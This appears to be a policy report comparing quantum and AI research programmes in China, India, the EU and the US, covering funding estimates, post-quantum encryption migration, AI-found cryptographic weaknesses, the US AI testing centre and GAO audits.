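Companies can also bid to solve problems the government has published. The industry ministry set 17 quantum challenges in early 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Quantum Flywheel*. One was to build electronics that could control at least 1,000 qubits and respond in under a microsecond. Winning teams get money to start work and more if they succeed, so the scheme falls between a US research grant and the Department of Energy's quantum competition.

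State investment funds are the newest source of money. In December 2025, China launched the National Venture Guidance Fund, which aims to raise 1 trillion yuan ($146 billion) for strategic industries. Its three regional funds already have about 122 billion yuan ($17.5 billion), according to CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*. Ivezic warns against counting this money as quantum investment, because the funds also cover AI, semiconductors and other fields and have not disclosed the quantum share. Cheung puts the total raised by Chinese quantum companies by mid-March 2026 at 11.2 billion yuan ($1.6 billion).

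Analysts disagree about how patient state investors are. Cheung says they let companies put deployment ahead of profit. But in The Wire China's *The Quantum Panic* (2025), Elias Huber, a researcher at Peking University, says state funds tolerate less risk than private ones and sometimes make founders personally liable for an investment. Both could be true if a state fund can wait for a profit but its managers fear being blamed for a loss.

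### Where the $10 billion and $15 billion figures come from

The two figures cited most often for China's quantum spending are $10 billion for the Hefei laboratory and about $15 billion for the whole country.

The first appeared in English by 2017, when Popular Science's *China is opening a new quantum research supercenter* described a "$10 billion research center". RAND could not find that figure in Chinese-language media, which had reported $1.06 billion, and blamed a common translation error. Chinese counts large sums in *yi*, units of 100 million, so 7 billion yuan is 70 *yi*. A translator who misread this as 70 billion yuan would arrive at just over $10 billion. According to The Wire China, an official provincial statement also put the first phase of construction at under $1 billion. The $10 billion figure is therefore almost certainly wrong as a construction cost, though the laboratory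 may have received much more since.

The $15 billion figure is harder to trace. Its best-known source is the consultancy McKinsey, which wrote in *Betting big on quantum* (2022) that China had committed $15.3 billion in public funds. Ivezic says McKinsey has never explained how it calculated the figure.

McKinsey's total has a likely source, however. In 2018, an unnamed insider at the university that hosts the Hefei laboratory told Chinese media that the state would invest more than 100 billion yuan in the long term (Zhao 2018). Two years later, the South China Morning Post reported in *How China hopes to win the quantum technology race* that state media expected investment in the national programme to reach 100 billion yuan, or $14.8 billion, by 2022. RAND cites a provincial newspaper's report of plans for $2.95 billion a year from 2017 to 2022, which is almost the same amount over five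 years. At the 2021 exchange rate of about 6.5 yuan to the dollar, 100 billion yuan was worth $15.4 billion. This match suggests that McKinsey's total began as a plan rather than a record of spending, though it does not prove that McKinsey used these reports.

The Quantum Insider's *China's Quantum Sector Sees Investment Surge as Larger Funding Rounds Return* (2026) explains the total differently, saying it includes an estimated $10 billion for the Hefei laboratory. If so, most of the total rests on the probable translation error. The total is unreliable under either explanation.

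Chinese scientists have given far lower figures. Pan and four colleagues wrote in *Quantum information research in China* (2019) that public funding had totalled about $987 million over ten years. RAND's breakdown of their data gives $84 million a year for 2016 to 2019. That seems too low, because the initial investment in Pan's laboratory was larger than his estimate for the whole country over those years, though some of the laboratory's money may not have arrived by then. Pan said in 2019 that the laboratory had drawn about $400 million in government funding, according to IQST's *Chinese scientists are at the forefront of the quantum revolution* (2019).

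Lu Chao-Yang, a physicist who works with Pan, said in 2023 that the real total was perhaps 25% of $15 billion, or a little under $4 billion. Lu knows the field well but may not see what provinces, state-owned companies and the armed forces spend. He also has some reason to play the figure down. In 2021 he told *New Scientist* that Chinese researchers were "still waiting for the real money".

Discounting China's $15.3 billion total does not make it reliable, because its basis is unknown. CSIS's *Quantum Technology Global Competition* mentions experts who think China's announced investments are only about 60% effective, which would reduce the total to $9.2 billion. Such figures also grow easily. MERICS could not verify a report of $150 billion, which it attributes to McKinsey, and its own summary gives $15 billion without a source.

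The most sensible conclusion is still RAND's, that we cannot tell whether China has spent more or less than the United States. Published figures for China imply anything from $84 million to about $3 billion a year. Edward Parker of RAND told a congressional commission that the two countries probably both spend far more than anyone else (Parker (2024)). China has clearly spent enough to build a laboratory, satellites and a national network, so a total of several billion dollars is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a precise comparison with the United States. SCSP (2026), a Washington think tank, nevertheless compared $15 billion for China with roughly $6 billion in US research spending over seven years. If the Chinese figure began as a plan, that comparison sets planned spending against actual spending.

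### China's AI programme

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017 to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it added the "AI Plus" policy, which focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. The policy calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the current five-year plan then called for AI Plus to be carried out in full.

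China spreads responsibility for AI widely. The National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, coordinates AI Plus, while other ministries and the provinces apply it in areas such as manufacturing and health. State-backed laboratories in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen do research, and a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), set up in 2025, buys shares in companies. Some cities give small firms vouchers for computing time.

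There is no public total for all this, and neither the AI nor the quantum programme seems to have an independent public evaluation like the British one. Adoption targets are also a poor measure of benefits, because a factory could install an AI agent to satisfy local officials and hardly use it.

### India's two missions

India comes closest to using "mission" in the narrow sense, because each programme has a cabinet decision, a budget and an end date. The cabinet approved the National Quantum Mission in April 2023 with 60.0365 billion rupees (about $730 million at the time) for the eight years to March 2031. The Department of Science and Technology runs it, under a governing board led by Ajai Chowdhry, a co-founder of the technology company HCL.

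The mission's targets include building quantum computers with 50 to 1,000 physical qubits within eight years and secure quantum communication by satellite over 2,000 kilometres. The range for computers is so wide that India could claim success with a machine smaller than those other countries already have. Most of the research goes through four hubs, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and the Indian Institutes of Technology in Madras, Bombay and Delhi. Each hub covers one area, such as computing or sensing, and shares money with groups at other institutions. Start-ups can apply for separate support.

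The IndiaAI Mission followed in March 2024, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. A unit of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs it. About 44% of the budget is for computing power. The government signs up private cloud providers and pays part of the bill when a start-up, university or public body rents chips from them, instead of buying most of the chips itself. By the end of 2025, providers had offered about 38,000 AI chips through the scheme. Companies building Indian-language models, such as Sarvam AI, receive much of their support as computing time.

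Both missions have received money more slowly than the headline totals suggest:

| Mission | Average implied by the announced total | Annual budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | About 750 crore rupees a year | 427 crore for 2024–25; 600 crore for 2025–26 |
| AI | About 2,070 crore rupees a year | 552 crore for 2024–25, later cut to 173 crore; 2,000 crore for 2025–26; 1,000 crore for 2026–27 |

The finance ministry made the cut to 173 crore when it revised its estimates during the year, so the AI mission was on course to use less than a third of its first full budget. A slow start is normal for a new programme that has to write rules and choose suppliers, but the later reduction to 1,000 crore makes it unlikely that the mission will spend its full amount within five years. These are budget figures, and laboratories and companies may have spent less. India's Comptroller and Auditor General can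 audit both missions, and a parliamentary committee reviews each department's spending requests.

### Central direction and long commitments

China's quantum communication network is the best argument for central direction. It covers about 12,000 kilometres, according to MERICS, and the state began building it before there was any commercial demand. The basic technology already worked, the government was the main customer, and state-owned companies could lay the cables. The same approach has worked less well in quantum computing, where MERICS thinks the United States is still ahead. Nobody yet knows which type of qubit will work best, so a government that tells everyone what to build is more likely to be wrong. Private companies also matter more in quantum computing, and Alibaba and Baidu both closed their teams.

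*Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, by staff of the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China is using "industrial-scale funding and centralized coordination" to dominate quantum systems. This argument underrates the competition between Chinese provinces and relies on a claim about funding that, as RAND found, nobody outside the Chinese government can measure.

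The EU's decentralised approach lets member states try different methods, which is useful while the technology is uncertain, but auditors found that the Commission did not have an accurate list of its own AI projects. A shared record of who is funding what would help, and it would not require anyone to give up control of their budget. The US budget crosscuts already provide part of such a record.

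Long commitments are also less firm than they sound. A ten-year settlement lets Britain's quantum computing centre sign long leases and offer engineers permanent jobs, but UKRI's wider quantum allocation covers only four years. The EU fixes its budget for seven years, which protects programmes once they begin, but the latest budget started late, and this cost AI research €600 million. India announces totals for five or eight years and then decides every February how much to provide. China's five-year plans keep a subject on the agenda for a long time, but RAND says the government often misses its own spending goals.

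The United States has kept federal funding for quantum research at about $1 billion a year since 2022 through annual appropriations, even after the 2018 Act's funding clauses lapsed. Steady political support may therefore matter more than the formal length of a commitment. A long commitment probably helps most with projects that take years to build and are hard to pause, such as laboratories or satellites.

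| Programme | Founding document | Who is in charge | Announced money | How it reaches laboratories and firms | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, quantum | Programme set up in 2013; 2023 strategy | Science department and UKRI | £2.5 billion over ten years | University hubs, company grants, national centre, procurement | Consultants, separately for each part |
| Britain, AI | 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan | Science department | £2 billion in the 2025 spending review | Public supercomputers, support for companies, growth zones | The department itself; National Audit Office if it chooses |
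| EU, quantum | 2018 Flagship; 2025 strategy; Act planned | European Commission, with member states | €1 billion over ten years for the Flagship | Competitive grants, pilot lines | Commission; European Court of Auditors if it chooses |
| EU, AI | 2018 plan, updated in 2021 | European Commission; EuroHPC for AI factories | €1 billion a year, 2021 to 2027 | Competitive grants, computing time | European Court of Auditors |
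| China, quantum | Five-year plans | Party leadership, ministries and provinces | No reliable total | National laboratory, research grants, open challenges, state funds | No public evaluation found |
| China, AI | 2017 plan; 2025 AI Plus policy | State Council, planning commission and provinces | No published total | State laboratories, investment funds, computing vouchers | No public evaluation found |
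| India, quantum | 2023 cabinet decision | Department of Science and Technology | 6,004 crore rupees over eight years | Four hubs, support for start-ups | Parliamentary committee; national auditor if it chooses |
| India, AI | 2024 cabinet decision | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 10,372 crore rupees over five years | Subsidised computing time, support for start-ups | Parliamentary committee; national auditor if it chooses |

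## How do the programmes handle the security risks of their own technologies?

A large enough quantum computer would break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The US government has a replacement for that encryption and a timetable for adopting it. It has nothing comparable for AI, where the main federal testing centre gets about $10 million a year and has no dedicated statute. AI has also disrupted the timetable for replacing encryption. In December 2026, two companies disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in encryption now in use.

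### What a quantum computer could read

Banks, websites and government agencies rely on public-key cryptography, which uses a public key and a secret one. The two keys are linked by a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main methods, this calculation is multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the factors of 3,233 takes longer, and real keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method, relies on a different calculation that is hard to reverse. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could reverse both. In June 2025, GAO told Congress that such a machine might break today's public-key methods in hours or days, compared with billions of years for an ordinary computer.

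GAO said that some experts expected a quantum computer able to break older encryption, which would probably need millions of physical qubits, in 10 to 20 years. But an adversary can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it when such a machine exists. If an agency uses the older encryption in 2029 to send a file that must stay secret for 20 years, and the machine arrives in 2040, anyone who kept a copy could read the file nine years too early. Switching to better encryption in 2035 would not protect that file, because the copy would already exist.

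Digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Agencies can usually replace them a little later, because a forger needs a powerful enough quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures.

### New standards and a deadline

NIST approved its first post-quantum cryptography standards in 2024. The two most important rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both run on ordinary computers. Few organisations had switched to the new standards by June 2026, according to *White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* (Willrich, 2026).

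That month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It sets these main deadlines:

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | Name an official to lead the migration | Every agency |
| 20 September 2026 | Tell agencies to review their most important systems and plan the switch | OMB |
| 19 December 2026 | Begin a trial migration, to finish by the end of 2027, and speed up checks on encryption products | NIST |
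| 19 December 2026 | Propose a rule making certain contractors meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030 | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council |
| 19 March 2027 | Publish guidance on listing the encryption inside hardware and software | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| 31 December 2030 | Use post-quantum methods to agree keys on the most important systems | Every agency |
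| 31 December 2031 | Use post-quantum signatures on the same systems | Every agency |

The first two dates have passed, but it is unclear whether the agencies met them.

The order's 2030 and 2031 deadlines cover only "high value assets" and systems where a failure would do the most damage. Some news reports described them more broadly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the order moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) also applied the 2030 and 2031 dates to critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The order only has agencies help those companies write plans, though some may have to comply as federal contractors. The deadlines also exclude national security systems, which hold classified or military information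 and follow the NSA's rules. New purchases for those systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027.

The order provides no money. In 2024, OMB estimated that moving the government's priority systems would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, but warned that the figure was very rough. Finishing before 2035 would probably change the cost.

### GAO's search for someone in charge

In November 2024, GAO found that the United States had parts of a strategy for the quantum threat, in documents published over eight years, but no single body in charge of it. OMB was responsible for federal systems and NIST for standards, but nobody had clear responsibility for persuading the rest of the economy to switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

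The documents also had no measures of progress. They did not define when a quantum computer would count as a threat, for example by naming the type of key it could break and how quickly. One document assessed the risk to 55 essential national functions, such as distributing electricity, but there was no similar assessment for federal agencies. GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created within the White House in 2021, lead the effort and fill these gaps. The office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation and had not acted on it by June 2025.

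The 2026 order puts the National Cyber Director and OMB's director jointly in charge, rather than a single leader, and gives agencies dates that GAO can check. It still does not define what makes a quantum computer a threat or set targets for private companies outside federal contracts.

The order gives no role to OSTP or SCQIS, which coordinate the NQI. This is reasonable, because replacing encryption mostly involves buying and updating software, which OMB has more power to influence. But it means the officials who promote quantum computers and those who protect against them work through separate structures.

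### What the AI companies found

AI models were helping to attack cryptography by July 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results, neither of which affected systems in use. One was an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key.

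On 30 November, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reported that the company said the attack it described was not practical but had left it "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use.

More serious news, about different findings, followed two days later, when the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum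 standards do not share these weaknesses. They have not named the affected cryptography or published their own methods.

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Soghoian also reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256, one such curve, was "broken".

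The word "broken" can mislead, because cryptographers call a method broken if any attack beats the ones it was designed to resist. Breaking P-256 is supposed to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that needed 2¹¹⁰ steps would be about 260,000 times faster and would count as a break, but a supercomputer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need around 41 million years. The real attack could be much better or worse than this.

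### A migration plan without a quantum computer

The planned replacement for today's encryption has not changed. The 2026 order defines post-quantum cryptography as resistant to both quantum and ordinary computers, so agencies can protect themselves from the new weaknesses by switching to it, as they were already supposed to do. However, the federal timetable looks too slow. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, at least three and a half years before the federal deadline for key agreement. NIST (2026) has told organisations to speed up, and Soghoian says NIST will soon publish earlier dates for retiring the old methods.

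The government's dates came from estimates of when a quantum computer might arrive. Such a machine would need large factories and millions of qubits, so outsiders can roughly follow the progress towards it. A mathematical attack gives much less warning. If it runs on ordinary computers, a hostile government could discover it privately and use it without building anything. Officials can therefore no longer treat the small size of today's quantum hardware as evidence that they have until the 2030s.

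The extra year for signatures is also harder to defend, because if an attack on elliptic curves became practical next year, a criminal could start forging software updates immediately. The extra year makes sense if the main danger is that someone will decrypt stored data years from now.

The November research on lattices raises a smaller concern about the new standards. Some systems combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both, but this gives less protection if the curve is weak. Agencies therefore need systems that let them replace one cryptographic method with another without rebuilding everything, a property called crypto-agility. A second signature standard that NIST approved in 2024 does not use lattices, so an alternative already exists for signatures.

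Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems offline, and compares it to the year 2000 computer problem without the years of planning and testing. GAO noted that some older industrial equipment lacks the computing power to run the new methods, so its owners may have to replace it. It would make sense to move long-lived secrets and widely trusted signatures first and give minor systems more time.

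The cryptographer Matthew Green is more hopeful about the timing. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, he argued that AI has become good at codebreaking just as the world is choosing new codes. Weak candidates such as HAWK can therefore fail before anyone depends on them.

### Who tests the AI systems?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is the nearest thing the US government has to a safety inspector for AI. It evaluates advanced models, develops tests and writes guidance, but companies take part voluntarily. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with the centre. The benchmark should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

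The centre started as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, first to its better-known name and more recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Renaming it was easy because no law establishes the centre. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, no more than the 2018 quantum Act allowed each year for a single NSF quantum centre.

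The centre has changed leaders repeatedly this year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre hired and fired one director within days in April. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings, while others think a closer link to the president might bring it more money.

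The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This seems true of its safety reports on particular AI systems, which members of Congress began asking about in August, but the centre still publishes some technical work. On 24 November, it sought comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much more people can do with AI than without it.

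The House bill to put the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but $20 million is only about a quarter of what Britain spends on its equivalent.

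In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). The administration has so far preferred a voluntary pact. President Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", and the government has not explained how it will check that they comply.

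### Do the AI research programmes have to assess risk?

The programmes have a few specific duties to address the security risks of their own technologies, but no general one. Under the 2020 AI Act, institutes that work on a particular sector must study safety and security in that sector, and the Department of Energy must review its own risk policies. Neither duty requires a research team to find out whether a new model is dangerous before releasing it.

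The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission deals mainly with protecting the platform, for example through rules on cybersecurity and suppliers. It does not require DOE to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether an AI agent might act outside its instructions. It also does not list harms or accidents among the topics for the mission's annual report. DOE's laboratories have long experience with dangerous materials and may well assess these risks anyway. An explicit duty to do so would matter most for automated laboratories, where an AI system's mistake can have physical effects.

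### One threat with a remedy, several without

The quantum threat is unusually easy to manage. Scientists know which calculation would break which encryption, NIST has approved replacements, and OMB can count how many systems have switched. The December findings came from AI, but they fit this pattern because the affected methods have a known substitute.

Most AI risks are harder to assess and fix than the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. Experts disagree about how likely an advanced system is to escape human control, and about how much current models help people who want to make weapons. A test can show that a model answers difficult chemistry questions, but not whether a person with those answers could produce a chemical weapon. An agency also can't simply replace a risky AI model with a safe one of the same ability, as it can replace RSA with the quantum-resistant ML-KEM. Developers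 can make a model refuse certain requests, but users may find ways around this.

AI policy needs continuing tests and someone able to act on the results, whereas post-quantum migration mainly needs a deadline and a budget. The government has organised its work on migration, the easier problem, better than its work on AI security. It also seems to have learned of the encryption weaknesses only because the companies that found them reported them.

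### Export controls and the case for openness

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from rivals. Since 2024, the Department of Commerce has required licences to export quantum computers above certain performance levels, along with some components. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export, though the rules generally exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish.

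Export controls on AI have focused on advanced chips, which the United States began restricting for China in 2022. They may now extend to the models themselves. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reported that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. If this is accurate, it is a much more direct control than any duty in the research programmes. Such a licence might not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A bipartisan bill from October would have NIST write guidance on preventing distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

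For quantum research, the government also relies on counterintelligence. The June 2026 innovation order expands the Quantum Information Science and Technology Counterintelligence Protection Team, which studies foreign threats to American laboratories and companies. Advice on preventing theft could help a small start-up with no security staff. But scientists have reason to be wary of such work. In 2022 the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, an earlier programme against Chinese espionage, after complaints that it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent.

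GAO thinks export controls are necessary for national security but may make it harder for quantum researchers to work with foreign scientists, and that visa rules complicate hiring. These restrictions could greatly hinder research because the supply chain is global and several of the strongest companies in DARPA's programme are based in allied countries. Strict controls on a few machines and components would probably do less harm than broad limits on who may work in a laboratory.

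Cryptographers object to secrecy for a different reason. They trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Outside checks also catch mistakes. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), Green explained that anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours, while a subtle speed-up like the AES result needs expert review even if it comes with a computer-checked proof.

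The companies have a good reason to withhold their December methods for now, since publishing them could help attackers before most systems have switched. But Soghoian says the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so the public must rely on hints and rumours. He also points out that the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, might already have known of the weaknesses and kept quiet, though there is no public evidence that it did. The government has a process for deciding when to reveal security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to have a say in such decisions. They could, for example, help set a date for publishing the December findings, once the most important systems have switched.

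## What do audits and results say about the US programmes?

GAO reported in March 2026 that the National Quantum Initiative has broad goals for quantum computing but no agreed way to measure progress towards them. Agencies can point to hundreds of research papers, thousands of students and some successful companies, but these counts don't show how much would have happened without the programmes. Most of the published figures for AI research are counts of users.

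### How GAO judged the quantum strategy

GAO conducted the audit from August 2024 to March 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Its main evidence was seven government documents. The most important was the National Strategic Overview for Quantum Information Science, which SCQIS published in September 2018. The others were a 2020 summary of public comments on it and five annual budget reports. The auditors also interviewed officials from the four bodies that chair SCQIS, staff at three national laboratories and representatives of six quantum computing companies. They visited four companies, each trying a different type of hardware.

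GAO then compared the documents with six characteristics it thinks a national strategy should have. It first set these out in 2004 for strategies against terrorism, and has since applied them to subjects such as high-performance computing and the quantum threat to encryption. Two analysts rated the quantum documents, a third checked their evidence, and all three had to agree. For each characteristic, they started with the 2018 overview and searched the later documents only for anything it lacked.

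| Characteristic | What GAO looks for | Result for quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Why the strategy exists, what it covers and how officials wrote it | Fully met |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | The problems and threats it addresses | Fully met |
| Goals, subordinate objectives and performance measures | What it should achieve, by what steps, and how to judge the results | Partly met: six broad goals, but no specific objectives or measures |
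| Resources, investments and risk management | What it will cost and where the money should go | Partly met: no future budgets or assessment of federal infrastructure |
| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Who does what, and how they work together | Partly met: a list of agencies without their specific roles |
| Integration and implementation | How it fits with other strategies and with agencies' own plans | Partly met: links to other strategies, but no combined agency plans |

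GAO's audit covers only quantum computing, which gets about a fifth of federal quantum research money, so the plans for sensing and networking could be better or worse. GAO assessed strategy documents rather than research, and a strategy could have all six characteristics and still fund the wrong experiments. GAO expects that filling the gaps could save money and speed up progress, but it did not test whether strategies with all six produce better results.

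### What the strategy leaves out

The 2018 overview has six goals, such as taking a "science-first approach" and creating a "quantum-smart workforce". Almost any quantum research project would support at least one of them. The annual reports describe agencies' work towards these goals, such as prize challenges and new laboratories, but GAO found no measures for judging the results. A useful measure might be the error rate of the best logical qubit in a federally funded laboratory, or how long a start-up waits to use a chip foundry. Without such measures, SCQIS would struggle to tell when a programme was failing.

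SCQIS has not assessed what facilities quantum computing needs, although the 2018 Act requires it to assess and recommend federal infrastructure. Agencies have done parts of this work. A report that NIST commissioned on its own buildings found that postponed maintenance was affecting research, and DOE has described a need for more test sites. Some companies told GAO that they had trouble getting access to specialised facilities, but no national document shows where the shortages are worst. The June 2026 executive order calls for more shared facilities, so the government could choose their locations and equipment before it knows which facilities researchers most need.

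The budget information is also late. The Act requires a report alongside the president's annual budget request, months before the fiscal year begins. All five reports came out after the fiscal year had started, which helps explain why GAO found no budgets for the year ahead. In August 2026, the latest report on the National Quantum Initiative's *Annual Reports* page was still the fiscal 2025 edition, published in December 2024, so two more reports seem to be overdue.

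OSTP officials told GAO that regular meetings keep the agencies coordinated and clear about their roles. But they gave the auditors no records of what the meetings had decided, and said such records might not always exist. The meetings may well be useful, since the people who run these programmes know one another and can settle many things by talking. Undocumented decisions are hard to enforce, though, and easily forgotten when officials change jobs, and the Coordination Office depends on staff on loan. Some companies also said that uncertainty made it hard to make their own investment decisions. If agencies had privately agreed to concentrate on certain components, for example, a supplier would have no way to know.

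### The plans that never came

The 2018 overview, published three months before the Act, said that each agency would write its own plan and that officials would then combine these into a national plan. An OSTP official told GAO that neither the agency plans nor the combined plan was complete in August 2025, almost seven years later. When the second five-year plan required by Congress fell due in December 2024, the National Science and Technology Council published a report that still called the 2018 overview the initiative's "overarching strategy".

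OSTP says the overview and the later documents together make up the strategy. GAO accepted this for its ratings and gave credit for anything useful in any of the documents. But it said undocumented meetings could not satisfy the Act's requirement to submit each plan.

A combined plan would matter most where one agency's work depends on another's. For example, DOE might need a new kind of superconducting chip while the nearest NSF-funded foundry was equipping itself for neutral atoms and photons. Each agency's plan could be sensible on its own, but only someone who read both would notice the mismatch. An OSTP official told GAO that even finished agency plans would not necessarily reflect a shared understanding of the purpose of federal quantum computing work.

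Research continued without the plans, and agencies increased their quantum spending, opened centres and renewed them during these years. The missing plans are a greater problem for Congress, which has spent three years debating whether to expand the initiative with no plan to compare with the results.

### Are national targets practical?

OSTP and other officials told GAO that specific national objectives for quantum computing were impractical because the technology is so young and the economic value of a quantum computer is unclear. They wanted each agency to set objectives that suit its own work. DOE did this in its 2024 roadmap, which sets a first milestone of 1,000 physical qubits with low error rates within five years.

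GAO replied that separate objectives may not add up to a national goal. It also suggested finding out whether quantum computing has a direct economic advantage, an objective that suits an uncertain technology. DARPA's benchmarking programme already contributes to that objective.

The officials are right that some targets would be premature. If the government had committed in 2018 to a certain number of superconducting qubits, it might have taken money from neutral atoms just as they were becoming a serious alternative. That is a reason not to commit to one design, but the objectives and measures GAO asked for need not favour any design. An error rate or the cost of a calculation can apply to every type of hardware.

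Three months after the audit came out, President Trump ordered agencies to work towards a scientifically useful quantum computer, and DOE set a 2028 target for one. Whether or not the date is realistic, setting it also weakens the government's argument, because officials had told GAO that this kind of objective was impractical.

OSTP neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to update the strategy, though it had no concerns about the wording. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in May 2026. In June, the president ordered an update, which is due on 19 December and could close some of the gaps.

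### The same tests for the Genesis Mission

GAO's audit did not cover the Genesis Mission. The table below is an informal attempt to apply the same six tests to the executive order that launched it, and the judgements are not GAO's.

| Test | What the order provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | A purpose and a list of scientific fields | An account of how officials developed the plan |
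| Problem definition and risk assessment | A case for combining federal data and computing; security rules for the platform | An assessment of the harm that its AI models or agents might cause |
| Goals, objectives and measures | At least 20 scientific challenges, dated tasks and a yearly report on advances | Definitions and starting values for measuring those advances |
| Resources and investments | Inventories of computers, datasets and laboratories | An estimate of the total cost |
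| Roles and coordination | Two named leaders and specific tasks for the energy secretary | Specific roles for most other agencies; a clear way to settle disputes |
| Integration and implementation | Coordination through the National Science and Technology Council | A separate plan from each participating agency |

On this reading, the order partly meets all six tests. It does better than the quantum strategy in two areas where GAO found gaps. It turns a broad purpose into a list of scientific problems, and it makes one official responsible for identifying the equipment and data the government already has. The order and the quantum strategy have the same greatest weakness, which is that nobody has said how to measure success.

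The comparison is a little unfair to both programmes. Genesis loses credit for not explaining how officials wrote its executive order, a fairly minor omission because an executive order is an instruction and does not normally include that explanation. The quantum strategy could earn credit from seven documents. Adding DOE's published challenges and project lists would improve the result for Genesis, but it would still have no cost estimate or definition of scientific productivity.

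It is unclear whether GAO has similarly audited how agencies coordinate AI research as a whole. The 2020 AI Act requires the national research strategy to include metrics, so GAO could start by checking whether the 2023 strategy has usable ones and whether anybody has collected the data. The European Court of Auditors has already done something similar for the EU.

### What the advisory committee found

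The quantum initiative's advisory committee reached a more favourable conclusion in June 2023. It found that the programme had increased the country's capacity for quantum research in its first five years, that quantum technology was critical to economic and national security, and that major scientific and engineering problems remained (National Quantum Initiative, 2023).

The committee published its report on 2 June 2023, less than six months after its first meeting on 16 December 2022, according to the timeline in *NQIAC Report on Renewing the National Quantum Initiative* (Tahan, 2023). Members debated draft findings in public in March and approved the final version in May.

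The finding about capacity is probably correct. Federal spending had more than doubled since 2019, and there were new centres at both NSF and DOE. But having more capacity is little evidence that the agencies used it well. The official summary of the review does not quantify the increase or compare it with what might have happened otherwise.

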